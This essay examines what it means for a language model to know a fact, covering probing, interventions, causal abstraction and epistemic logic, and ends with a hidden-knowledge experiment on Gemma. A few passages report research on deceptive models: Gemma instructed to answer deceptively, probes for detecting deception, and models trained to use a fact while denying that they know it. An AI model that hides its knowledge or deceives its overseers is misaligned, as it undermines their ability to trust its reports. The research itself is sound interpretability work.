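$$F(r) = F(r')$$

In a transformer, $F$ also takes the vectors at other tokens as input, so either $r$ should stand for the vectors at all tokens in that layer, or the other vectors should be held fixed.

This relation always gives a true partition, because each state has exactly one output and the cells group states by output. It doesn't require choosing a family of decoders or a limit on their weights. Under the possible-worlds rule, the network knows whatever is true of every input whose state falls in the same cell as the current one.

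In the verb example there are eight states and four cells, each of which contains one state for men and one for women.

| Subject | Text | Probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Formal | 0.957 |
| Singular | Informal | 0.948 |
| Plural | Formal | 0.052 |
| Plural | Informal | 0.043 |

The network's later layers can use the number of the subject and the formality of the text, but not the gender. An ideal observer or a linear probe could recover all three. Treating the later layers as the observer seems to supply the missing distinction between information that is present in a representation and information the network can use.

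Unfortunately, it fails for real language models if the output is the full next-token distribution. The last step multiplies the final state $h$ by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Two states $h$ and $h'$ give the same probabilities only if their scores differ by the same constant for every token:

$$U(h-h') = c\,(1,1,\dots,1)^\top$$

There are far more equations than unknowns, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens while a state has only a few thousand entries. Unless $U$ has a special pattern, the only solution is therefore $h = h'$. By the injectivity theorem, different prompts almost always have different final states in a decoder-only model, so their next-token distributions also differ. Each cell then contains a single prompt, and the network again counts as knowing everything that the prompt determines, including the prime factors of any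 number in it.

### Which output should count

Counting only the most likely token makes the cells much larger. In the verb example, the cells then distinguish the number of the subject but not formality. A language model has at most one cell for each token in its vocabulary, so all prompts that lead to "Paris" share a cell, whether they are about the capital of France or the home of the Eiffel Tower.

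Under this version, a single mistake can also mean that the network doesn't know an answer it gets right. Suppose a network that adds two-digit numbers correctly answers 91 to 27 + 64 but also answers 91 to 28 + 62. The cell for 91 then contains a problem whose sum is 90, so the network doesn't know that 27 + 64 is 91. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a notion of representation that allows for mistakes. Part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. Possible-worlds knowledge can't meet the last condition, because nobody can know something false.

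A compromise is to count outputs as the same if they are within some tolerance of each other. Small differences can then add up again, as they did for an observer with limited weights, so a tolerance gives a partition only when the outputs form tight clusters separated by wide gaps. In the verb example, a tolerance of one percentage point merges formal with informal and nothing else.

A state can affect tokens that the model generates much later, so the choice of output also includes how far ahead to look. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) estimates how much of a feature's influence is direct and how much is "pre-cached", meaning that it helps with later tokens. States that differ only in a pre-cached feature could be nearly equivalent for the next token but not for the rest of the text.

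*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment on models that reason in writing before they answer. Swapping part of a model's internal state often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The original and swapped states therefore differ in their effect on the next mention but look almost equivalent for the final answer. Calling them equivalent would require deciding in advance how large a difference to allow.

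### Removing a property, or swapping it

The equivalence relation shows whether two states lead to the same output, but not which property is responsible when the outputs differ. To find out, researchers change a property of a state and let the later layers run as usual.

The need for such tests was clear by 2021. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recount two findings from that year. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour.

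Elazar's group called their method amnesic probing. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes it, the researcher first checks that the states contain the property, then removes it and sees whether the model gets worse at predicting words. Performance should drop more than it does after removing the same amount of random information, and adding the property back should restore performance to near its original level. In the verb example, setting $r_3$ to 0 changes nothing, while setting $r_1$ to 0 makes the choice of verb almost random.

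A removal test can mislead even when done correctly. Linear erasure may leave the property available to the later layers, which are nonlinear. The network can also compensate. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that when researchers remove attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. An unchanged output after removal is therefore weak evidence that the network does not normally use the property.

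Adding a property can also mislead if the researcher adds too much of it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't recognise. Earlier researchers had pushed the state along this feature by about twice the state's length, and the model then declined to answer nearly every question about unknown people and things. Che and Li reproduced this effect, but the model's behaviour barely changed when they set the feature to values that occur with ordinary inputs.

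They therefore copy natural values between matched inputs. Call an input that shows the behaviour 1 and a similar one that doesn't 0, and let $B_{ij}$ be the average strength of the behaviour on input $i$ when the feature has the value it naturally takes on input $j$. Two ratios compare the effect of a copied value with the natural difference between the inputs:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{B_{01}-B_{00}}{B_{11}-B_{00}},\qquad \text{removal} = \frac{B_{11}-B_{10}}{B_{11}-B_{00}}$$

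The first measures how far the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, and the second how far the behaviour depends on it.

Installing a feature and removing it can have effects of very different sizes. Suppose two features both record that a name is unknown, and the model declines to answer if either is active. Installing one feature then produces the whole behaviour, while removing one has no effect. If the model declines only when both are active, installing one has no effect and removing one eliminates the behaviour. Che and Li found asymmetries of both kinds for the direction that separates known from unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installation had a strong effect and removal a weak one, while in Gemma removal had a stronger effect and installation a weak one. A failed removal test alone would have suggested that Llama makes little use of the direction.

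In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe reads with what affects the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and broke its internal states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large set. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the direction of a truth probe, and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

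Removing 16 features that ranked high in both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. This comparison favors the shared features, because they were chosen partly for how sensitive the answer is to them. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. Still, many of the features that matter most to the probe have little effect on the answer.

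### Why the most accurate probe can find an unused direction

A linear probe has the right form for a linear component, but the best linear probe may read the property from a direction that the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. Split the state into its principal components, which are directions along which the states vary without being correlated. A least-squares probe with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, trained on $n$ examples, gives each component the weight

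$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the property}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the property, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe gives far more weight to the component that hardly varies. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01.

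They tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol perfectly, a network needs to keep only the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and the correct output for any set of these probabilities is known exactly. They also tested Llama-2-7B on people's years of birth. They copied the component along the probe's direction from the model's state for one person to its state for another, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the first person's.

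The comparison method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions whose values produce the right output when swapped, regardless of decoding accuracy. All figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Method | Decoding error | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Probe, no penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Probe, with penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
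| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe, with penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 |

In both models, the probe that decoded best was the worst at identifying what the network uses. In Llama, not intervening also gives an error of 13.7. Overfitting may partly explain the low decoding error in Llama, because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the same 8,000 examples that trained the probe. Overfitting can't explain the result for the small transformer, because the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols.

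V-information has the same weakness, since it depends on the best decoder in V and not on which directions the later layers read. A penalty helps, but Emneby and colleagues chose its strength by looking at the interventions. If they had chosen it by decoding error, they would have used no penalty.

### Keeping only what the task needs

Another approach is to examine how much irrelevant information the state retains. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) start from what they call the readout fallacy. The raw input always contains enough information to work out the answer, so a network that just copies its input would pass any test based only on whether a strong decoder can find the answer.

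Their functional information bottleneck therefore adds a requirement that the state keep as little else as possible. In Shannon's terms, the best state solves

$$\min_R\ I(X;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Z;X|R)\le\alpha$$

The constraint limits how much information about $Z$ is in the input but missing from the state. Because mutual information is hard to estimate in neural networks, Kalburge and Lengyel replace both quantities with probes. They use one probe to decode the answer from the state, which should succeed, and another to reconstruct the input, which should fail.

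They trained small networks to estimate a quantity from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, whose overall activity varied from trial to trial. An ideal observer would use this input to compute a posterior, the probability of each possible value of the quantity. Earlier work had suggested that networks trained on such tasks represent the posterior. Probes could decode it reasonably well from the hidden layer. But for the most part, they could also reconstruct the input from that layer about as well as from a "copycat" network that passed its input along unchanged.

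In a harder task, networks had to track a changing quantity over 40 time steps with only 13 hidden units. They discarded some information about older inputs, but less than the ideal method does. Cutting the hidden layer to five units did not produce a compact code for the posterior either.

If the second probe could be an ideal observer, no layer of a decoder-only language model would pass, because the states identify the prompt. Kalburge and Lengyel also define a weaker standard, under which a state may keep irrelevant details as long as a linear readout can separate the posterior from them. This standard suits transformers better and is more like the partition that the later layers produce. But both standards rely on probes, so a state could meet either one even if the network never uses the answer the state contains.

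### Matching any algorithm to any network

To swap a property between two states, a researcher has to decide which part of the state holds it. That part is rarely a single number in real networks, so researchers learn an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the state as a new list of numbers, some of which represent the property. They apply the map to the states of two inputs, copy those numbers from one to the other, reverse the map and run the later layers. If the outputs change as a proposed algorithm predicts, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. Researchers call this approach causal abstraction, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is one way to find the map.

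*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer gives different inputs different states, that every layer has some state that leads to each output, and that the network is large enough for its neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps. Roughly speaking, the state identifies the input, so the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable directly from the input. The map can then be chosen so that every swap produces a state that gives the required output.

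They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads a text like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to" and has to continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, swaps gave the predicted output 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On a different task, swaps using the most complex maps succeeded more than 80% of the time in a small random network.

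Running the real later layers does not remove the outside observer, because the map is itself a decoder. A powerful enough map can perform computations that the network never does. A perfect score on a random network therefore resembles a probe's perfect score on a control task. Causal tests need a limit on the map for the same reason that V-information needs a choice of V.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms, but they deny that every such match is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. The experiments give this reply some support. The map for the name task failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. An ordinary test set would not have exposed this failure, because the maps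 did work on new sentences with familiar names.

The other reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively encouraging but admit they cannot justify it formally. They advise limiting the map to linear functions only if there is reason to believe the network encodes the property linearly. Geiger and colleagues likewise expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

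Even a linear map can make a network appear to use a mechanism that it doesn't use. In the verb example, two equally formal sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, could have the states $(1, r_2, -2)$ and $(1, r_2, 2)$. The direction $(-1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$ mixes number with gender. Copying the woman's component along this direction into the man's state adds $(-2, 0, 2)$, which gives $(-1, r_2, 0)$. The first coordinate now marks a plural, so the network answers "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the later layers never read $r_3$.

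Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, prove that a linear map can create such a feature whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another changes the output. They found a realistic case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A linear map located a "carry the one" variable, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as the school method predicts. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.

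The geometry was further evidence. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was orthogonal to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could align for a genuine feature, subject-verb agreement in a smaller model. Neither check is conclusive, since orthogonal directions can still interact in later layers, and the model may have compensated for the dimensions it lost.

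## Whose limits should decide what a network knows

Probing shows what an outside decoder can get from a network's state, and interventions show what the later layers do with that state. Neither method determines which of the two a researcher should mean by saying that the network knows something. Logicians have long dealt with a version of this question, because the possible-worlds definition of knowledge treats every agent as a perfect reasoner.

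### Logical omniscience

Under that definition, every agent knows all tautologies, however long and complicated, because a tautology such as "it is raining or it is not" is true in every situation. Every agent also knows every consequence of what it knows. Real reasoners fall well short of this logical omniscience. For example, Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic*, mention a chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate.

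Halpern and Pucella point out that an agent remains logically omniscient under any change to its indistinguishability relation, including one that makes it worse at telling situations apart. An observer with a cap on its weights and a tolerance for small differences knows fewer facts than an ideal observer, but it still knows every consequence of the facts it knows.

Logicians therefore distinguish implicit knowledge, everything that follows from the information in the agent's state, from explicit knowledge, what the agent can act on. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* applies the distinction to machines. Rosenschein's account, on which a machine knows whatever its state carries information about, describes implicit knowledge, while the older view that a machine knows the sentences it stores describes explicit knowledge.

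There is no standard definition of explicit knowledge. Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. One lists the statements the agent knows. Another requires the agent to be aware of a statement and know it implicitly. A third gives the agent an algorithm and defines its knowledge by the algorithm's answers. The last lets the agent consider impossible worlds, where even a tautology can be false. Under loose assumptions, all four can describe the same states of knowledge, but they differ in what they can describe once the agent has probabilities. With awareness, two logically equivalent statements always have the same probability, even if the agent cannot see that they are equivalent, while impossible worlds allow the probabilities to differ. The algorithmic approach is the natural one for neural networks, because probes and a network's later layers are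 both algorithms.

### Any algorithm, or the agent's own

In 1988 Yoram Moses proposed a notion of resource-bounded knowledge, on which some algorithm in a chosen class must be able to compute the fact. Let $r$ be the agent's local state, let $K\varphi$ mean that the agent implicitly knows a statement φ, and let $\mathcal C$ be the class, for example all polynomial-time algorithms. One way to write the condition is

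$$K^{\mathcal C}\varphi \text{ holds in } r \iff K\varphi \text{ holds in } r \text{ and some } A\in\mathcal C \text{ decides } K\varphi \text{ in every local state}$$

Six years later, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, replaced "some algorithm" with the agent's own. They split the local state into an algorithm $A$ and data $d$. The algorithm takes a statement and the data, and answers "Yes", "No" or "?". Explicit knowledge, written $X\varphi$, then has a simple condition:

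$$X\varphi \text{ holds in } (A,d) \iff A(\varphi,d)=\text{"Yes"}$$

"No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ.

Halpern and colleagues explain why the existence of a correct algorithm is not enough. In any one situation, the agent either knows φ or does not, so one of two trivial algorithms, "always say Yes" and "always say No", gives the right answer. The agent can run both, but it does not know which to trust.

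Requiring one algorithm to be right in every local state, just as a probe has to work across all states, removes most of this problem but not all of it. For example, the statement that some very distant decimal digit of π is 7 has the same truth value in every situation. One of the trivial algorithms therefore decides it everywhere, and an agent limited only by a class of algorithms knows the digit. Probing has the same limitation, because a label that never varies has no entropy and every probe can predict it.

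Factoring shows how the definitions differ. Suppose an agent's local state holds the product $N$ of two large primes and another number $m$, and let φ be the statement that $N$ has a prime factor below $m$. The two numbers determine whether φ is true, so the agent implicitly knows the answer. But an algorithm that could decide φ for every $N$ and $m$ could also be used to find the smaller factor by binary search. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide φ in every case, so the agent lacks resource-bounded knowledge. It also lacks algorithmic knowledge, unless its own algorithm happens to produce the answer. An agent that holds the factors as a secret key knows the answer in all three senses.

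Suppose that an efficient way to factor exists but nobody has found it. Everyone who holds $N$ then has resource-bounded knowledge of its factors, because some algorithm in the class can find them, but nobody has algorithmic knowledge of them until they run the method. The definitions also disagree if everyone always uses the same key. The class of efficient algorithms then includes one with that key written into it, so even an eavesdropper who has never seen the key counts as having resource-bounded knowledge of the messages. Halpern and colleagues note that a key can count either as data or as part of the algorithm, but for the eavesdropper it matters only whether they have the key.

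V-information resembles resource-bounded knowledge, with V as the class of decoders. Both credit the observer with whatever the best decoder in the class can do, even if the observer could never find that decoder. However, V-information allows errors and counts bits, while resource-bounded knowledge requires the right answer every time. Algorithmic knowledge resembles the trained network. The state is the data, and the later layers, with their weights fixed, are the algorithm. Halpern and colleagues give blackjack as an example. An expert who has counted the cards from earlier rounds has more data than a novice, and also a better algorithm. Even with the same data, the two players would know different things. Likewise, two networks could compute the same state at one layer and differ in what their later layers get from it.

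The definition of $X\varphi$ does not require $\varphi$ to be true, so Halpern and colleagues concede that it is strictly a notion of belief. They call an algorithm sound if its definite answers are always right, in which case explicit knowledge implies implicit knowledge. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" is sound.

Trained decoders are rarely sound. Halpern and Pucella studied algorithms that sometimes err, and concluded that a "Yes" from a reliable one is evidence for φ but need not make φ probable. Suppose a probe flags 95% of a model's deceptive answers and 5% of its honest ones. If 1% of all the answers are deceptive, only about 16% of the flagged ones are.

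### From information to use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation" and sort the meanings into three levels. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful for some goal or in a usable format. At the third, the system must use the information.

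Whether information is usable depends on the user. In Baker and colleagues' example, an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key and the means to apply it. They distinguish users inside the system, the system as a whole, and outsiders such as scientists. Dividing the second level between outsiders and the system itself gives four possible requirements for saying that a system knows a fact, and even in simple cases a system can meet some of them but not others.

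| Fact and system | State correlates with the fact | Limited outsider can extract it | System itself can | System itself does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, in a thermometer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prime factors, in an agent with only their product | Yes | No | No | No |
| An object's identity, in a person's retina | Yes | Not with a linear decoder | Yes | Yes |
| The subject's gender, in the verb example | Yes | Yes | Only after retraining | No |
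| The colour of her phone, in someone reading a cookbook | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No |

Each level suits different research, so Baker and colleagues do not rank them. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they relied on in their publications. Some visitors had a higher level in mind than the one they relied on in print, but nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but its result fits the history of probing, where researchers were often thinking about whether a network used a property but measured only whether a probe could decode it.

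Philosophers usually require more than any of these levels provides. Many require that a state be able to misrepresent, and some require that it acquired its role through a history of selection, which training could perhaps provide for a network. A belief must be the kind of thing that can be true or false. Knowledge generally requires a true representation that is justified or results from the agent's intellectual virtues. Baker and colleagues add that many researchers deny that language models genuinely understand language, even if the models have representations at all three levels. The four requirements therefore concern the weaker notion of a system having a fact available to use.

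### Correlation with the world

One advantage of requiring only a correlation is that nobody needs to choose a reader. This caution is valuable for protecting secrets. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) describes a contrived protocol in which an agent sends out its secret key one bit at a time. The standard adversary model allows an adversary to take messages apart, combine them, and decrypt them with keys it already has. The model doesn't include the ability to recognize that the bits spell out a key, so a security proof based on it would not rule out this leak. Under the possible-worlds definition, the adversary knows the key as soon as the last bit arrives, because only one key fits.

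Security researchers need the concept of explicit knowledge too. According to Pucella, the property they usually want is that one agent implicitly knows that the adversary cannot explicitly know the secret. If they defined the adversary's knowledge as implicit too, almost no encrypted message would count as secret.

Correlation is too weak a test for whether a network knows something. The height of the liquid in a thermometer varies with the temperature, but nothing in the thermometer responds to the height, and only the person reading it learns the temperature. Baker and colleagues note that, by this test, a heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. A language model would again know the prime factors of any number it reads.

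Correlation also cannot account for mistakes. People who put on glasses that flip or shift their view at first reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system still carries about as much information about the object's position as before, so the amount of information cannot explain the error.

### What an outsider can extract

When a claim is meant to help an outsider, the outsider's limits are the ones to consider. Engineers who build brain–computer interfaces look for neural activity from which a simple decoder can predict an intended movement, and use it to control a device such as a robotic arm. Whether the brain reads that activity the same way matters less to them. Someone who wants to hide gender from a classifier, or to monitor a model for signs of deception, is in a similar position. Claims about outsiders are also easy to test, because anyone can build the decoder and see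 whether it works.

What an outside observer can extract from a system is a poor guide to what the system itself knows, because it can credit the system with too much knowledge or too little. It credits too much if a thermometer counts as knowing the temperature because a person can read it. Similarly, software can log people in by recognising their brain waves, but this does not mean that their brains know the password. A study that Hu and colleagues cite found that researchers can decode an object's category from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people will categorise the object.

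An outside observer's probe can also miss information that a network uses. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but in a form that a linear decoder cannot read. A person's visual system extracts it in several stages. A researcher with only a linear probe would therefore find no object identity in signals that the person uses to recognize objects.

The usual fix is to choose decoders that resemble the system's own parts, as Pimentel and colleagues did with attention heads. In neuroscience the standard choice is a linear decoder, which stands in for one further stage of processing. Baker and colleagues point out that a linear decoder may be too weak, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too strong, since each neuron has only a limited number of connections. Anyone who argues about the right decoder on these grounds is asking what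 the system could do rather than what an outsider can.

### What the network could extract

Much of what people know plays no part in what they are doing at the moment. Kubono and Tojo give the example of a woman who knows the colour of her smartphone but is not thinking about it because she is reading a cookbook, though she could say it if asked. It would likewise be odd to say that a language model stops knowing the capital of France whenever it is writing code. On this view, knowledge is an ability that a system has even if it never has occasion to use it.

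It is hard to decide what may change before the ability shows itself. If the weights may change, the standard is far too lenient, because the network in the verb example would count as knowing the subject's gender. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone. She will be able to use the phrase once she learns the language, but she does not yet know what it means. They use the case to show that potential use matters for the study of learning, which is true, but the learning she has yet to do is what separates her from someone who knows the meaning. An account of present knowledge should therefore keep the weights fixed and vary only the input.

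Varying the input can also supply too much. Kubono and Tojo consider two students who have learned the same theorems and must say whether an angle $x$ in a diagram is 30 degrees. The solution uses the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, but only one student thinks of it.

Fagin and Halpern's original logic of awareness defines explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness. The second student implicitly knows that $x$ is 30 degrees because it follows from theorems she has learned. She is also aware of the statement because it is in the exam question. She therefore explicitly knows the answer under this definition, even though she cannot work it out.

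Kubono and Tojo fix this by changing which situations she can tell apart. Call the actual situation $w$. In another situation, $v$, everything she is aware of is the same as in $w$, but an intermediate step she never thought of is false. In a third, $u$, the angle is not 30 degrees. She cannot tell $w$ from $v$ because she is unaware of the step. Without the step, nothing rules out $u$ when she is in $v$. This chain from $w$ to $u$ means that she does not explicitly know the size of the angle.

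A student may solve a problem only after the examiner reminds her of a theorem, in which case the reminder supplied part of the solution. A hint in a prompt can likewise supply part of a language model's answer. A fair test of what a model could do therefore has to fix the range of prompts in advance and exclude any that contain a missing step.

### What the network does extract

The information a system actually uses best explains its behaviour. A thermostat differs from a thermometer because its reading switches the heating on and off. In a subtler example from Halpern and colleagues, a programmer says that A should keep sending B a message until A knows that B has received it, and so writes a program that waits for B's acknowledgement. Before the acknowledgement arrives, A may get a message from C that C could only have sent if B had already received A's original message. A's state now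 implies that B has received it, and a short piece of reasoning would show this, but the program never checks. Explaining why A is still sending requires knowing what its algorithm tests for.

The cookbook reader is an obvious problem for this standard. So is working memory, since a brain may hold an item that never affects any action. One could count the effect on memory as a use, but then almost any lasting trace would count as one.

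Knowing that a system uses a state also leaves open what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still debate whether the state represents food or merely small moving objects. Interventions may not even identify the part of the system responsible for a behavior. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing, while birds with permanent damage to the region recovered the ability to sing. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits.

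A network can also use a fact for one output and not for another. The Alignment Forum post *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* describes models that researchers trained to apply a particular fact in their work but deny knowing it when asked. Such a model appears not to have the fact if we look only at its answers to direct questions.

What a network can extract with fixed weights, over a stated range of inputs, seems the best of the four standards for ordinary claims about what it knows. This standard excludes the thermometer and the unread direction for gender as cases of knowledge, but includes the colour of the phone. Evidence that a network can extract a fact still has to come from use, because the only way to show this is to find inputs on which it does.

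### An experiment on hidden knowledge

The part-of-speech tag of "walk" varies from input to input, but a fact learned in training, such as who made a particular bus, is the same in every run of the network. If only the inputs vary, any network counts as knowing who made the bus, just as it counts as knowing the digits of π. One way to avoid this is to vary the facts, as Li and colleagues did with their invented biographies. Another is to vary the proposed answer and test whether the network can tell right answers from wrong ones.

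Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, took the second approach. For a question $q$, let $C$ be the set of correct answers, in all their wordings, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to $S$, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$k(q;S)=\frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in C}\ \sum_{w\in W}\mathbf 1\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big]$$

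The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Knowledge is perfect if the share is 1. The full definition also averages over rewordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording per question. A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it may also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

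Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was not among them. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong.

The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model was shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state that the model computes after reading the question and the answer.

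Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the verdict can change. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
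| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By the probe's ranking, Gemma knows the answer perfectly. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so an observer who accepted only answers above 50% would reject all six.

The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its score was on average 40% higher than the best external one, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

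Much of the difference between the models depends on the choice of external score. The probability of "True" was always the best of the three, and it did especially well for Llama, whose gap would have been considerably larger without it. So when a model only has to judge an answer, it can express some of the knowledge that it fails to express when it has to produce one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports a related result using outputs alone. When models answer wrongly or say they are unsure, the right answer is often among the high-probability candidates.

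### What the trained probe limits

The probe probably did not contain the facts itself, unlike the text-writing decoders that Li and colleagues tested. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and filtered out overlaps with the test facts. A probe trained on half as many questions did almost as well. The information that distinguishes Volvo from BMW in the example must therefore come from Gemma.

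The probe did learn from its labels which differences between states go with correct answers. To keep it from merely learning which questions the model can answer, Gekhman and colleagues trained it mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This sensible precaution may have introduced another clue, because the right answers in training matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes the model's output more random. The probe may have learned to favour answers worded like the dataset's, which include the correct answers added by hand. A control with wrong answers in the same style would help rule this out.

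Even if the ranking reflects only correctness, it does not show that Gemma's later layers can read the same difference, let alone that they do. The state also comes after the model has processed the proposed answer, so the experiment tests recognition rather than recall. A person may recognise a name they could not have recalled. Selecting the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, but this requires already knowing the answer.

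The comparison with "every" external score also requires limiting which scores count. Gekhman and colleagues tried three, and a better prompt might narrow the gap, while a better probe might widen it. If an external score could be any function of the model's full next-token probabilities, there might be no hidden knowledge, because those probabilities generally identify the prompt. An unlimited function could rebuild the prompt, recompute the hidden state and apply the probe. The gap is real, but it is between a linear probe of hidden states and three simple scores computed from outputs.

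### Making an ascription testable

An experiment could refute the claim "Gemma knows who made the Volvo B58" only if the claim specified a set of alternatives and where the knowledge is supposed to be. The alternatives could be wrong answers that the model must reject or different facts that it might have learned. If BMW is not among them, nearly any score will rank Volvo first. A claim about the model's state at the end of the question concerns recall, while a claim about its state after a proposed answer concerns recognition.

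A researcher who claims that a network knows a fact must also specify the reader. If the reader is an outside decoder, the researcher must state the decoder's family, its training labels and its access to the weights. If the reader is the network itself, the weights stay fixed, and the researcher must state which prompts are allowed and which output counts. A claim that the network uses the fact also requires an intervention and a prediction of how it will change that output.

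Finally, someone has to decide what counts as success before looking at the results. It could mean ranking the right answer first, giving it a high probability, or saving a certain number of bits. The probe on Gemma's states ranked the right answer first but did not give it a high probability. The tolerance for errors also matters, especially if the fact is rare.

These choices turn the claim about Gemma into three testable claims, all true of the same weights. A linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions ranks both correct answers above the four wrong ones. When asked whether each answer is correct, Gemma gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. When asked for an answer, it usually says "BMW".
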